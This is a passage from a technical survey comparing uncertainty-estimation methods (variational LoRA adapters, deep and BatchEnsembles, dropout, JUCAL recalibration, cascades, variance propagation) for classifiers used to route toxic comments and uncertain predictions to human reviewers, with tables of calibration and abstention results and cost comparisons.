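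Lin and colleagues report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and up to 76% in NLL relative to ordinary LoRA, on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. In Cong and colleagues' table, BLoB's average reductions were 71% and 70%. These figures don't show which method is better, because they compare the best case on one group of models with an average on another. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true label to the others. This lowers confidence by itself, so a fair baseline would have to use it too.

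BLoB and IVON-LoRA need a full pass through the language model for every sampled adapter. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, avoid this by learning a distribution only for the last layer. Each class c has a Gaussian over its last-layer weights, with mean μ_c and covariance S_c. For a text with true label y, whose features φ are the input to the last layer, the expected log-likelihood is at least

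μ_yᵀφ − ln Σ_c exp(μ_cᵀφ + ½φᵀS_cφ)

This expression replaces the expected log-likelihood in the ELBO, so training needs no random draws. The term φᵀS_cφ is the variance of the logit for class c, and a larger variance makes the bound worse. With mean logits of 3 for the true class and 0 for the other, the loss is 0.05 if neither logit has any variance. If both have a variance of 2, the bound on the loss is 1.05, although the true expected loss is only about 0.18. Training on this bound therefore penalizes logit variance more than training on the exact ELBO would. Xiang and colleagues report that the bound stayed tight in their experiments, which implies that the variances on the training texts were small.

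A last-layer method depends on different kinds of text having different features, and ordinary LoRA can make those features less distinct. Xiang and colleagues measure the problem by the stable rank of the correction BA, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Each singular value is the strength with which the matrix acts in one direction. A rank-8 correction with one direction of strength 1 and seven of strength 0.1 has a stable rank of only 1.07. They note that the stable rank of LoRA corrections is often close to 1, so the correction acts mainly in one direction however large r is. They instead write the correction as UΛVᵀ and keep the columns of U at right angles to each other, and likewise the columns of V, so they can't all collapse into one direction.

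After training, they refine the last layer's covariance with a Laplace approximation. They tested the method on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights and report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on familiar and shifted questions. This result for last-layer variational inference is better than the one Seligmann and colleagues got with DistilBERT, but the two studies differ in model, adapter, form of covariance and tasks.

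These studies don't show whether a LoRA ensemble or a variational adapter is better. Cong and colleagues' comparison has no LoRA ensemble, and Gabetni and colleagues' comparison on SST-2 has no learned distribution over the adapter's weights. The two comparisons also use different models and tasks, so their figures cannot be combined. The LoRA ensemble's weak result on SST-2 comes from three adapters on one small test set, with a baseline that was only mildly overconfident. On tasks where a single adapter is as overconfident as it was on WinoGrande, averaging several adapters could lower the NLL much more if they make different mistakes. A fair test would use the same language model for both methods, fit a temperature for each on familiar text, and evaluate both on text from a new source.

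## Abstaining text classifiers and human review

In the earlier two-model example, the model with the worse probabilities was better at choosing which cases to pass to a person. This sometimes happens with real text classifiers too.

### A limited review budget

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, measured how well a toxicity classifier and a team of moderators perform together when the moderators have time for only a fraction α of the comments. The classifier sends them the comments with the highest review scores, and its own labels stand for the rest. If the moderators never make mistakes, then

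joint accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. Suppose a classifier mislabels 370 of 10,000 comments and the moderators check 100. If 40 of those 100 were wrong, review efficiency is 40% and accuracy rises from 96.3% to 96.7%. A calibrated two-class classifier is right half the time even on its least certain comments, so reviewing those comments first cannot give an efficiency much above 50%.

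Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when few comments are toxic, so Kivlichan and colleagues preferred a joint AUROC. The ordinary AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The joint version treats every comment reviewed by a human as correctly labelled at every threshold.

The training data for the BERT classifiers were comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.6% of them toxic. The test data were further Wikipedia comments and CivilComments, which contains comments from about 50 news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. The methods were a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, a deep ensemble of ten networks, SNGP (which turns BERT into an approximate Gaussian process), and an ensemble of SNGP networks. Monte Carlo dropout is the only one of these that can be read as a variational approximation.

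They trained each method with the usual NLL and again with focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. This gives easy examples less weight, but it also distorts the predicted probabilities. With γ = 2, for instance, if a comment's true probability of being toxic is 0.9, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts about 0.69.

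The table shows results on the news comments before any human review. "Error AUROC" is the AUROC for error detection.

| Loss and method | Brier score | ECE | Error AUROC | Toxicity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL: single network | 0.0246 | 1.3% | 0.941 | 0.780 |
| NLL: Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0241 | 1.4% | 0.950 | 0.781 |
| NLL: deep ensemble | 0.0242 | 1.4% | 0.942 | 0.785 |
| NLL: SNGP ensemble | 0.0248 | 0.8% | 0.946 | 0.775 |
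| Focal: single network | 0.0377 | 19.7% | 0.944 | 0.801 |
| Focal: Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0360 | 19.0% | 0.948 | 0.801 |
| Focal: deep ensemble | 0.0381 | 20.0% | 0.946 | 0.804 |
| Focal: SNGP ensemble | 0.0266 | 1.8% | 0.948 | 0.800 |

### The best collaborator

On Wikipedia comments, the SNGP ensemble trained with focal loss was the best-calibrated classifier, with the lowest ECE (0.75%) and the lowest Brier score. It also performed best when combined with human review, with the highest joint AUROC.

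On news comments, the deep ensemble trained with focal loss had the highest joint AUROC but the worst ECE and Brier score of all ten classifiers. Since it was about 98% accurate, nearly all of its 20% ECE must come from underconfidence, which focal loss tends to produce. Pulling every probability towards 0.5 worsens calibration but need not change how the comments are ranked, and both the joint AUROC and the choice of comments to review depend on that ranking.

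The ensemble's lead was small and depended on the score. By a joint score based on precision and recall, the SNGP ensemble came first on news comments too. Among classifiers trained with the NLL, dropout had the highest joint accuracy on news comments when moderators reviewed less than about 5% of them, but it never had the best joint AUROC. Dropout's advantage in accuracy is hard to interpret because all the classifiers trained with the NLL were between 96.3% and 96.7% accurate, while labelling every news comment acceptable would be about 97.5% accurate.

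Kivlichan and colleagues also conclude that focal loss makes uncertainty a worse guide to errors, but the drop they cite may only reflect a lower error rate. For the single network on news comments, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors fell from 0.358 to 0.302. This area tends to fall when errors become rarer, and focal loss cut the error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%. The error AUROC, which does not depend on how common errors are, rose slightly.

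Sites commonly review the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. On Wikipedia comments, switching to those with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 improved the joint AUROC more than any change of method or loss, at every review budget tested. When the budget was large, however, reviewing the comments with the highest predicted toxicity caught more errors, because false alarms outnumbered missed toxic comments.

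The experiment used stored labels instead of real moderators. People probably disagree on many of the comments with a probability near 0.5, so a real team would correct fewer errors than the joint scores imply.

### Ambiguous comments and distance from the training data

Feature-distance detectors such as the Mahalanobis detector need less compute than an ensemble, but they can miss comments that need human review. A sarcastic comment, for example, can lie close to the training data and still be hard to label.

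Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, tested this on five toxicity datasets and three other tasks. In a broad comparison the year before, they had recommended combining feature-distance scores with extra penalties during training, but neither that study nor other earlier work had focused on highly ambiguous tasks.

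They fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA, another pre-trained transformer, and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve. The table gives the change in that area for ELECTRA when a feature-distance score replaces softmax confidence. Negative numbers are improvements. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, DDU and a similar detector, RDE, estimate the spread of features separately for each class.

| Dataset | Mahalanobis | DDU | RDE | Hybrid |
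|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | −56% | −44% | −67% | −59% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | −7% | +7% | −11% | −10% |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | −10% | +52% | −17% | −15% |
| Twitter (toxicity) | +3% | +3% | +20% | −1% |
| ImplicitHate (toxicity) | +2% | +1% | +3% | +2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | +1% | −8% | 0% | −12% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five ratings) | +3% | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | +33% | +33% | +63% | +1% |

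Neither kind of score is consistently better for toxicity detection. Distance scores worked very well on ParaDetox and badly on Twitter, where the test set consists of tweets that annotators disagreed about. The Twitter result is to be expected if ambiguity causes most of the errors there.

The hybrid score in the last column ranks texts near the training data by softmax confidence alone. For most other texts, it averages their ranks by confidence and by Mahalanobis distance, using weights tuned on held-out data. It was often better than confidence alone and never much worse.

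Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that the hybrid helps little when the test texts differ from the training texts, because errors then come from unfamiliar inputs, which distance alone catches. Their results on Amazon contradict this. The Amazon test reviews were the easiest to tell apart from the training reviews, yet all three distance scores were far worse than confidence.

They also tested a deep ensemble. With ELECTRA, it was the only method that clearly beat softmax confidence on ImplicitHate and Amazon, while the hybrid beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. The Amazon result is more favorable to ensembles than that of Seligmann and colleagues, whose DistilBERT ensemble barely improved the NLL on Amazon reviews, but the two studies used different networks, reviews and scores. The main comparison uses only the area under the risk-coverage curve, so it does not show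 whether the ensemble's probabilities also improved.

### Recalibrating an ensemble with two constants

JUCAL allows a more direct comparison, because Heiss and colleagues report both kinds of score for the same ensembles. The method uses two constants. The first, c₁, is a temperature applied to every member. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the differences between members. With f_m for the logits of member m and f̄ for the members' average logits, the steps are:

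1. Replace each member's logits by [(1 − c₂)f̄ + c₂f_m]/c₁.
2. Apply the softmax to each member and average the probabilities.
3. Compute the NLL on held-out data.
4. Repeat for a grid of values of c₁ and c₂, and keep the pair with the lowest NLL.

Setting both constants to 1 gives the ordinary ensemble. When c₂ is above 1, the method lowers confidence mainly on inputs where the members disagree. Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes. On one comment, the gap between the two logits is 2 for both members, so the average probability is 0.88. On another, the gaps are 1.5 and 5, and the average is 0.91. With c₂ = 2 and c₁ = 1, the first comment stays at 0.88, but the second comment's gaps become −0.25 and 6.75 and its average falls to 0.72, so the site would now review it first. A single temperature applied to the averaged prediction could not have reversed their order.

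Heiss and colleagues used six text datasets, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it, and ran separate tests on images. A greedy search built the ensembles from a pool of fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2, T5 and similar models, so they are not deep ensembles in the strict sense. At each step the search added the model that lowered the held-out NLL most, and it could pick the same model more than once.

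The table shows ensembles of five models trained on the full data. The area is measured under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, so a larger area is better.

| Dataset | NLL: plain average | NLL: one temperature | NLL: JUCAL | Area: plain average | Area: one temperature | Area: JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.0376 | 0.0348 | 0.0290 | 0.9895 | 0.9895 | 0.9897 |
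| AG News | 0.1682 | 0.1618 | 0.1479 | 0.9810 | 0.9810 | 0.9829 |
| SST-2 | 0.1359 | 0.1208 | 0.1143 | 0.9840 | 0.9840 | 0.9842 |
| SetFit | 0.5465 | 0.5431 | 0.4965 | 0.8915 | 0.8915 | 0.9240 |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.5095 | 0.5012 | 0.4772 | 0.9103 | 0.9103 | 0.9211 |
| IMDB | 0.1171 | 0.1018 | 0.1005 | 0.9859 | 0.9859 | 0.9858 |

Fitting one temperature lowered the NLL on every dataset, by as much as 13% on IMDB, and left the area unchanged to four decimal places. Anyone choosing a method by raw NLL could therefore choose one whose improvement makes no difference to abstention. JUCAL improved both scores on five of the six datasets, but only the NLL on IMDB.

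The two scores can also rank ensemble sizes differently. On IMDB, fifty members had a lower NLL than five (0.1050 against 0.1171) but a smaller area (0.9838 against 0.9859). Temperature explains this NLL result, since five members had the lower NLL after fitting one temperature to each ensemble. Temperature did not explain the result on AG News with a tenth of the training data, where fifty members still had the lower NLL after scaling (0.196 against 0.205) and five still had the larger area (0.9769 against 0.9748).

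Heiss and colleagues emphasise that five ensemble members with JUCAL can outperform fifty with one temperature. With full training data, this held for the NLL on four of the six datasets and for the area on all six. With a tenth of the data, it held for the NLL on only one dataset and for the area on only two.

JUCAL needs enough labelled data to fit both constants. The held-out sets here contained between 5,000 and 112,000 texts, and the same data were used to select the ensemble and fit the constants. Heiss and colleagues suggest also using JUCAL on samples from variational approximations, but they did not test this.

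### Dropout inside attention

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, tried to make better use of dropout in an already fine-tuned BERT. Their method runs the network ten times with dropout on and measures how much each word's initial vector varies between passes. It then uses this variation, U, to change how the words attend to each other. If a_ij is the score that decides how much word i draws on word j, the default version replaces it with

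a_ij · exp(−λU_i)

where λ is a fixed constant, and averages the logits of the ten passes.

Hossain and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to unstable words. But the default factor depends only on word i, so it shrinks all of that word's scores by the same proportion. This spreads word i's attention more evenly, as a temperature above 1 would, whether or not the other words are stable. It is also unclear how well U measures a lack of data. Applying 10% dropout to a fixed number z gives a standard deviation of |z|/3, however many training examples contained the word. U had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the disagreement between passes on one dataset, but the correlation was weaker on another.

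The first two rows of the table are standard tests. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SQuAD, whether a passage answers a question. The other four rows test distribution shift. HANS and ANLI contain sentence pairs chosen to make common shortcuts fail. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Test set | ECE: plain BERT | ECE: dropout | ECE: UAT-LITE | AURC: plain BERT | AURC: dropout | AURC: UAT-LITE |
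|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 8.2% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 0.145 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 18.7% | 16.0% | 16.5% | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.318 |
| SNLI | 6.8% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| HANS | 30.9% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| ANLI | 42.1% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| IMDb | 10.0% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

UAT-LITE had a lower ECE than plain BERT on five of the six sets but a worse AURC on four. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than plain BERT on all six and also a worse AURC on four. Both methods made more errors than plain BERT on MNLI and IMDb, which partly explains the worse AURC. Dropout also had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on every set except HANS, so UAT-LITE's change to attention seems to add little.

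The paper's summary gives an average reduction in ECE of about 20% over plain BERT on MNLI, SQuAD and SST-2. But in its results, the average across the three datasets falls from 10.7% to 9.6%, a reduction of about 10%. Temperature scaling alone reduced the average to 3.7%.

Better calibration can still matter a lot to a user who sets a fixed confidence threshold. On SQuAD, plain BERT's confidence was at least 0.9 on 47% of the questions, but only 70% of those answers were right. After temperature scaling, no answer reached 0.9. The AURC was 0.3186 both before and after, as expected with two classes. Scaling would therefore make no difference to a user who always reviews the least certain half of the answers, but a user who automates every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 would go from automating 47% of them, with a 30% error rate, to automating none.

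Under severe distribution shift, ranking answers by confidence can fail. On ANLI, plain BERT was 31% accurate overall but only 27% accurate on answers it gave with confidence above 0.9. If the site sent BERT's least confident answers to a person, it would keep the less accurate ones.

### Learned distributions over the weights

Hossain and colleagues also trained a five-member deep ensemble and a network with variational inference on its last layer, but compared them only on calibration. The ensemble had a lower ECE than plain BERT on MNLI, SQuAD and SST-2. The variational network had a much lower ECE than both on SQuAD (11.9%), but a higher ECE than plain BERT on MNLI (9.6%) and SST-2 (13.6% against 5.3%). The abstention results leave out both methods, so they do not show whether the ensemble or the variational network would choose better cases for review.

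In *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024) compared variational classifiers with classifiers that used Monte Carlo dropout or DropConnect, which switches off random weights in the last layer. They trained the classifiers on six sets of medical texts in English and French, and did not test an ensemble. The main results cover only DropConnect, because it had the highest average F1 score on held-out data.

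They found that DropConnect tended to improve calibration, although the choice of dataset affected every score much more. DropConnect's effect on the error AUROC, which they computed from entropy, was less consistent. With general-purpose pre-trained networks, it raised the AUROC on two of the six datasets and lowered it on four, by at most 1.6 points in either direction. With networks pre-trained on medical text, it raised the AUROC on four datasets and lowered it on two, and the largest gain was 4.4 points.

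Sinha and colleagues' choice of DropConnect does not show that the variational classifiers were worse at abstaining, because F1 scores only the predicted labels.

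## What the extra training buys at equal cost

Most of the comparisons so far set five or ten trained networks against one, so the ensemble used more resources as well as a different method. A comparison with equal resources has to count training, storage and prediction separately, because each method saves on a different one.

### The bill

Suppose the moderation site fine-tunes a classifier the size of BERT, with about 110 million weights, of which 1,538 are in the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues give formulas for the number of operations the main methods need. If a pass through the whole network takes m operations and the last layer takes d of them, averaging k predictions takes mk operations for an ensemble, a mean-field network or dropout, but m + d(k − 1) for a last-layer method. The table applies these formulas to the site's classifier, in multiples of a single network.

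| Method | Training runs | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, with or without temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean-field, ten samples | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Last-layer mean-field, ten samples | 1 | 1.00001 | 1.0001 |

With ten samples per comment, the mean-field network takes twice as much computation to run as the five-member ensemble, but less to train. Which takes less overall depends on how much the site trains and how many comments it gets. Training on one comment takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much as the forward pass itself. Three rounds of fine-tuning one network on 100,000 comments therefore equal about 900,000 forward passes. The ensemble needs 4.5 million passes to train and five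 per comment to run, while the mean-field network needs 0.9 million and ten per comment. The totals are equal after 720,000 comments, which a site with 100,000 comments a day reaches in about a week.

The site could also draw fewer samples. On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues found that the Brier scores of dropout and mean-field networks improved little beyond five samples. With five samples, the mean-field network takes as much computation to run as the ensemble. It always uses less computation in total, but after ten million comments the ensemble has used only 7% more. For a fine-tuned classifier with heavy traffic, the extra training is a small part of the total computation. It matters much more when each member has to be pre-trained separately.

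### Five members or fifty

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on blurred images. Larger ensembles did better, but five networks gave most of the gain.

The Brier score explains why. If members are independent draws from the same training procedure, the expected Brier score of an ensemble of M is

B(M) = B(∞) + v/M

where v is the variance of a member's predicted probabilities, summed over classes and averaged over inputs. Five members achieve 80% of the largest possible gain, ten achieve 90% and fifty achieve 98%. The NLL follows this rule only approximately, but the rule fits the ImageNet results from the original 2016 study of deep ensembles well. Given the NLLs of one network and of five, it predicts 0.790 for ten, and the measured value was 0.789.

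By the same rule, two members achieve half the possible gain, so a site with a small budget can still benefit from training two networks instead of five.

### One larger network

A user could also use the extra computation to train a single larger network. The double-width networks that Ovadia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were no better calibrated under shift than ordinary ones, and no more accurate. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights and the computation, since most layers then have twice as many inputs and outputs, so the wide network was still less than half the size of the ten-member ensemble it was meant to match.

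In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) matched a single network to an ensemble by its score on familiar images instead of its size, then compared the two under distribution shift. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4 both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. They also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 across the newer ones, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles.

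A broader test used 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. For single networks, the relationship between the error rates on familiar and shifted images is almost linear. An ensemble with extra robustness would have a lower error rate on shifted images than this line predicts. The ensembles fell on the line, and the coefficients of lines fitted separately to single networks and ensembles differed by at most 1%. Abe and colleagues found no clear difference for the NLL or Brier score either.

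They also confirmed that members disagree more on shifted images, measuring disagreement by the variance of the predictions. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted ones. Disagreement rose mainly because each member was less certain. This is a reason to doubt that disagreement measures unfamiliarity separately from ordinary ambiguity.

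The two studies are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues show that one particular enlargement of a small network was not enough to match an ensemble, while Abe and colleagues show that an ensemble has no further advantage over a single network that matches it on familiar data. The test used by Abe and colleagues does not cover the largest lead that Ovadia and colleagues reported for ensembles, which was for ECE under strong corruption. They could not apply the test to ECE because a single network's ECE on familiar images hardly predicts its ECE on shifted ones. They used a related calibration measure instead and found no advantage for ensembles.

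A single network that matches an ensemble's scores may also need a different amount of computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a network is not always easy, and they leave the choice to the user's budget. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared larger single networks with ensembles by computation per prediction. They trained two families of ImageNet networks in five sizes each and made a two-member ensemble of every size. For abstention, a larger single network was slightly better when computation was low, and the ensemble was better when it was high. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs, so a comparison by training computation should give roughly the same result.

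Ensembles had a clearer advantage in OOD detection. Larger networks were not reliably better at flagging unfamiliar images, and in one family they were sometimes worse on photographs of plants. Ensembles consistently produced fewer false positives than their individual members. A larger network may therefore replace an ensemble under the mild shifts that Abe and colleagues mainly studied, but it is less dependable when the inputs belong to no known class. Both studies used images, and neither tested fine-tuned text classifiers, for which ensembling often helps much less.

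### Sharing most of the weights

BatchEnsemble reduces storage by sharing one set of weights among all members. Two short vectors rescale the rows and columns of each layer's weight matrix, as in Rank-1 variational inference, but each member i learns its own pair, r_i and s_i, instead of drawing it from a distribution. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1,008,000 numbers instead of four million. LoRA ensembles also save storage by sharing a large set of weights.

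Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) introduced BatchEnsemble and reported that, with four members, it ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble and used a third of the memory. The speedup comes from parallel hardware. Each input still has to be processed once per member, so the speedup shrinks if the processor is already fully used. On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble trained for 50% more epochs than a single network and reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for the single network and 81.0% for the ordinary ensemble.

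Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) got a much weaker result in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using four members or four dropout passes, and tested it on familiar images, the most severe corruptions and images of house numbers.

| Method | Familiar: NLL | Corrupted: NLL | Corrupted: ECE | House numbers: AUROC | Weights | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
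| Single network | 0.237 | 2.545 | 32.3% | 0.893 | 11.2 million | 15 min |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.210 | 2.054 | 25.1% | 0.884 | 11.2 million | 18 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 2.357 | 30.8% | 0.888 | 11.2 million | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 1.682 | 20.6% | 0.924 | 44.7 million | 75 min |

BatchEnsemble achieved 8% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL on familiar images and 22% on corrupted ones. Its members' average disagreement on house numbers was only 0.010, against 0.277 for the deep ensemble. It also saved little training time, because Zamyatin and colleagues showed every example to every member. Dropout did better on both kinds of image with less than a third of the training time.

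Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to the larger networks and longer training that Wen and colleagues used. Network size alone cannot explain it, because the single network in the 2020 comparison was equally large, but the longer training might explain some of it.

On tables and time series, BatchEnsemble did much better. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* compared ten-member BatchEnsembles and deep ensembles built from small networks. On the task of predicting high incomes from the census records of 48,842 people, BatchEnsemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score than the deep ensemble, and it was more accurate at every level of coverage. Its probabilities were still better when the test set included people with extreme values that the training set lacked. The other two classification tables are weak tests of any method because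 they had only 569 and 5,404 rows, and on familiar data even the single network often tied with the ensembles.

The paper suggests that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, make it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ. It acknowledges that this does not explain why Zamyatin and colleagues also found near-identical members in a non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Another possible reason, from Wen and colleagues, is that members stay closer to their different starting points when training data are scarce, which would help on small tables.

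The initial values of r_i and s_i may also matter. The study of tabular data used random signs, while Zamyatin and colleagues drew the values from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The weights of two members therefore start with a cosine similarity of about zero in the first study and about 1/1.25² = 0.64 in the second. Neither study tested whether this difference explains their results.

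Another way to reduce training is to keep several checkpoints from a single run and use their predictions to decide when to abstain. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reports that this retains much of a deep ensemble's effectiveness without the extra training. The user still has to store and run every checkpoint.

### Calling the second network only when it matters

A cascade reduces the computation needed for prediction by running one ensemble member first and calling another only if the first leaves the decision in doubt. Older cascades sent every input whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to the next member. That improves accuracy over all inputs, but it wastes computation on comments whose predictions are so uncertain that a person will review them anyway.

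Xia and Bouganis pass on only the inputs near the line between answering and abstaining. If the moderation site wants to automate 80% of its comments, their method works as follows:

1. On held-out comments, find the first network's uncertainty at the 80th percentile.
2. Mark a window from the 70th to the 90th percentile.
3. Run the first network on each new comment. If its uncertainty falls outside the window, keep its prediction.
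4. If it falls inside, run the second network and average the two predictions.
5. Answer or abstain using a new threshold, fitted to the uncertainties that the whole cascade produces.

About 20% of familiar comments need the second network, so familiar comments take 1.2 passes on average. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A packed ensemble, included for comparison, places several smaller networks inside one larger network.

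| Method | Coverage at 5% error | Error at 80% coverage | Operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 billion | 40 ms |
| Deep ensemble of two | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 billion | 84 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 billion | 51 ms |
| Packed ensemble of four | 53.7% | 12.7% | 9.29 billion | 68 ms |

The cascade achieved 85% of the ensemble's gain in coverage with a fifth of the ensemble's extra operations. It does not reduce training or storage, because both networks must still be trained and stored. It improves decisions only near the chosen threshold. The other 80% of inputs keep the first network's probabilities, so a site that needs calibrated probabilities on every comment would benefit little.

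Cascades can slow down under distribution shift. If the threshold lies among the most uncertain familiar inputs, many unfamiliar inputs may fall inside the window and trigger the second network. Xia and Bouganis restored most of the speed by recomputing the percentiles from incoming data, which requires no labels. The site would have to recompute them whenever its traffic changed, for example after an influx of comments in Finnish.

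### Reading a variational posterior in one pass

Repeated sampling takes the most computation in variational networks. Wieczorek and colleagues avoid most of it with calibrated variance propagation, which sends a mean and a variance through the network instead of a single value. They apply it to networks trained with IVON, which already stores a mean and a spread for every weight.

For an output y = Σ w_j x_j with independent weights and inputs, the mean is Σ μ_w μ_x and the variance is

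Var[y] = Σ [(σ_w² + μ_w²)σ_x² + σ_w²μ_x²]

where each weight and input has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. A weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, applied to a fixed input of 2, gives an output with mean 1 and variance 0.04.

Nonlinear steps need more care. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is normally distributed across sampled networks, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit outputs 0 if the network uses only mean weights, but its average output over the sampled networks is about 0.40, because ReLU keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to 0. An earlier method replaced each nonlinear function with a straight line, which also gives 0 here. Calibrated variance propagation uses the exact average. It also corrects normalisation layers, which divide by the spread of a layer's values. It adds the average variance when it estimates that spread.

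The method still ignores correlations between values within a layer, and the resulting errors build up with depth. To compensate, Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variances at key layers by constants fitted on held-out data. Without these constants, average coverage at 1% error across six tests fell from 28.7% to 26.4%. At the output, they sample the logits many times and average the probabilities, which adds almost no computation.

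The table shows the share of inputs each method could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 1%. The NLVR2 task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and the VQAv2 task is to answer questions about a single photograph.

| Method | Relative time | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | NLVR2 | VQAv2 (ViLT network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 0.9–1.0 | 23.7% | 52.8% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
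| Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 0.9–1.0 | 23.5% | 51.9% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 23.0% | 56.0% | 21.8% | 15.7% |
| Calibrated variance propagation | 2.2–2.9 | 23.8% | 56.9% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The single pass matched or beat four samples on all four tests and took less time. On ImageNet, it took nearly three times as long as the mean weights, and the difference in how many images they answered was within the margin of error. The gains were larger on the two tasks that involve text. On NLVR2, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 5.9% to 1.2% but left coverage unchanged, while variance propagation improved both.

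Four samples are a modest standard for comparison, since earlier IVON results used 64. The method also roughly doubles the memory needed for a pass. Wieczorek and colleagues did not test OOD detection or compare their method with a deep ensemble.

A cascade of two networks needs two trainings and about 1.2 passes per comment. An IVON network with variance propagation needs one training and takes about as long as 2.5 passes per comment. Both store two numbers for each weight of a single network. With the training set assumed above, the cascade uses less total computation after about 700,000 comments. Only a direct test could show which method chooses better cases for human review.
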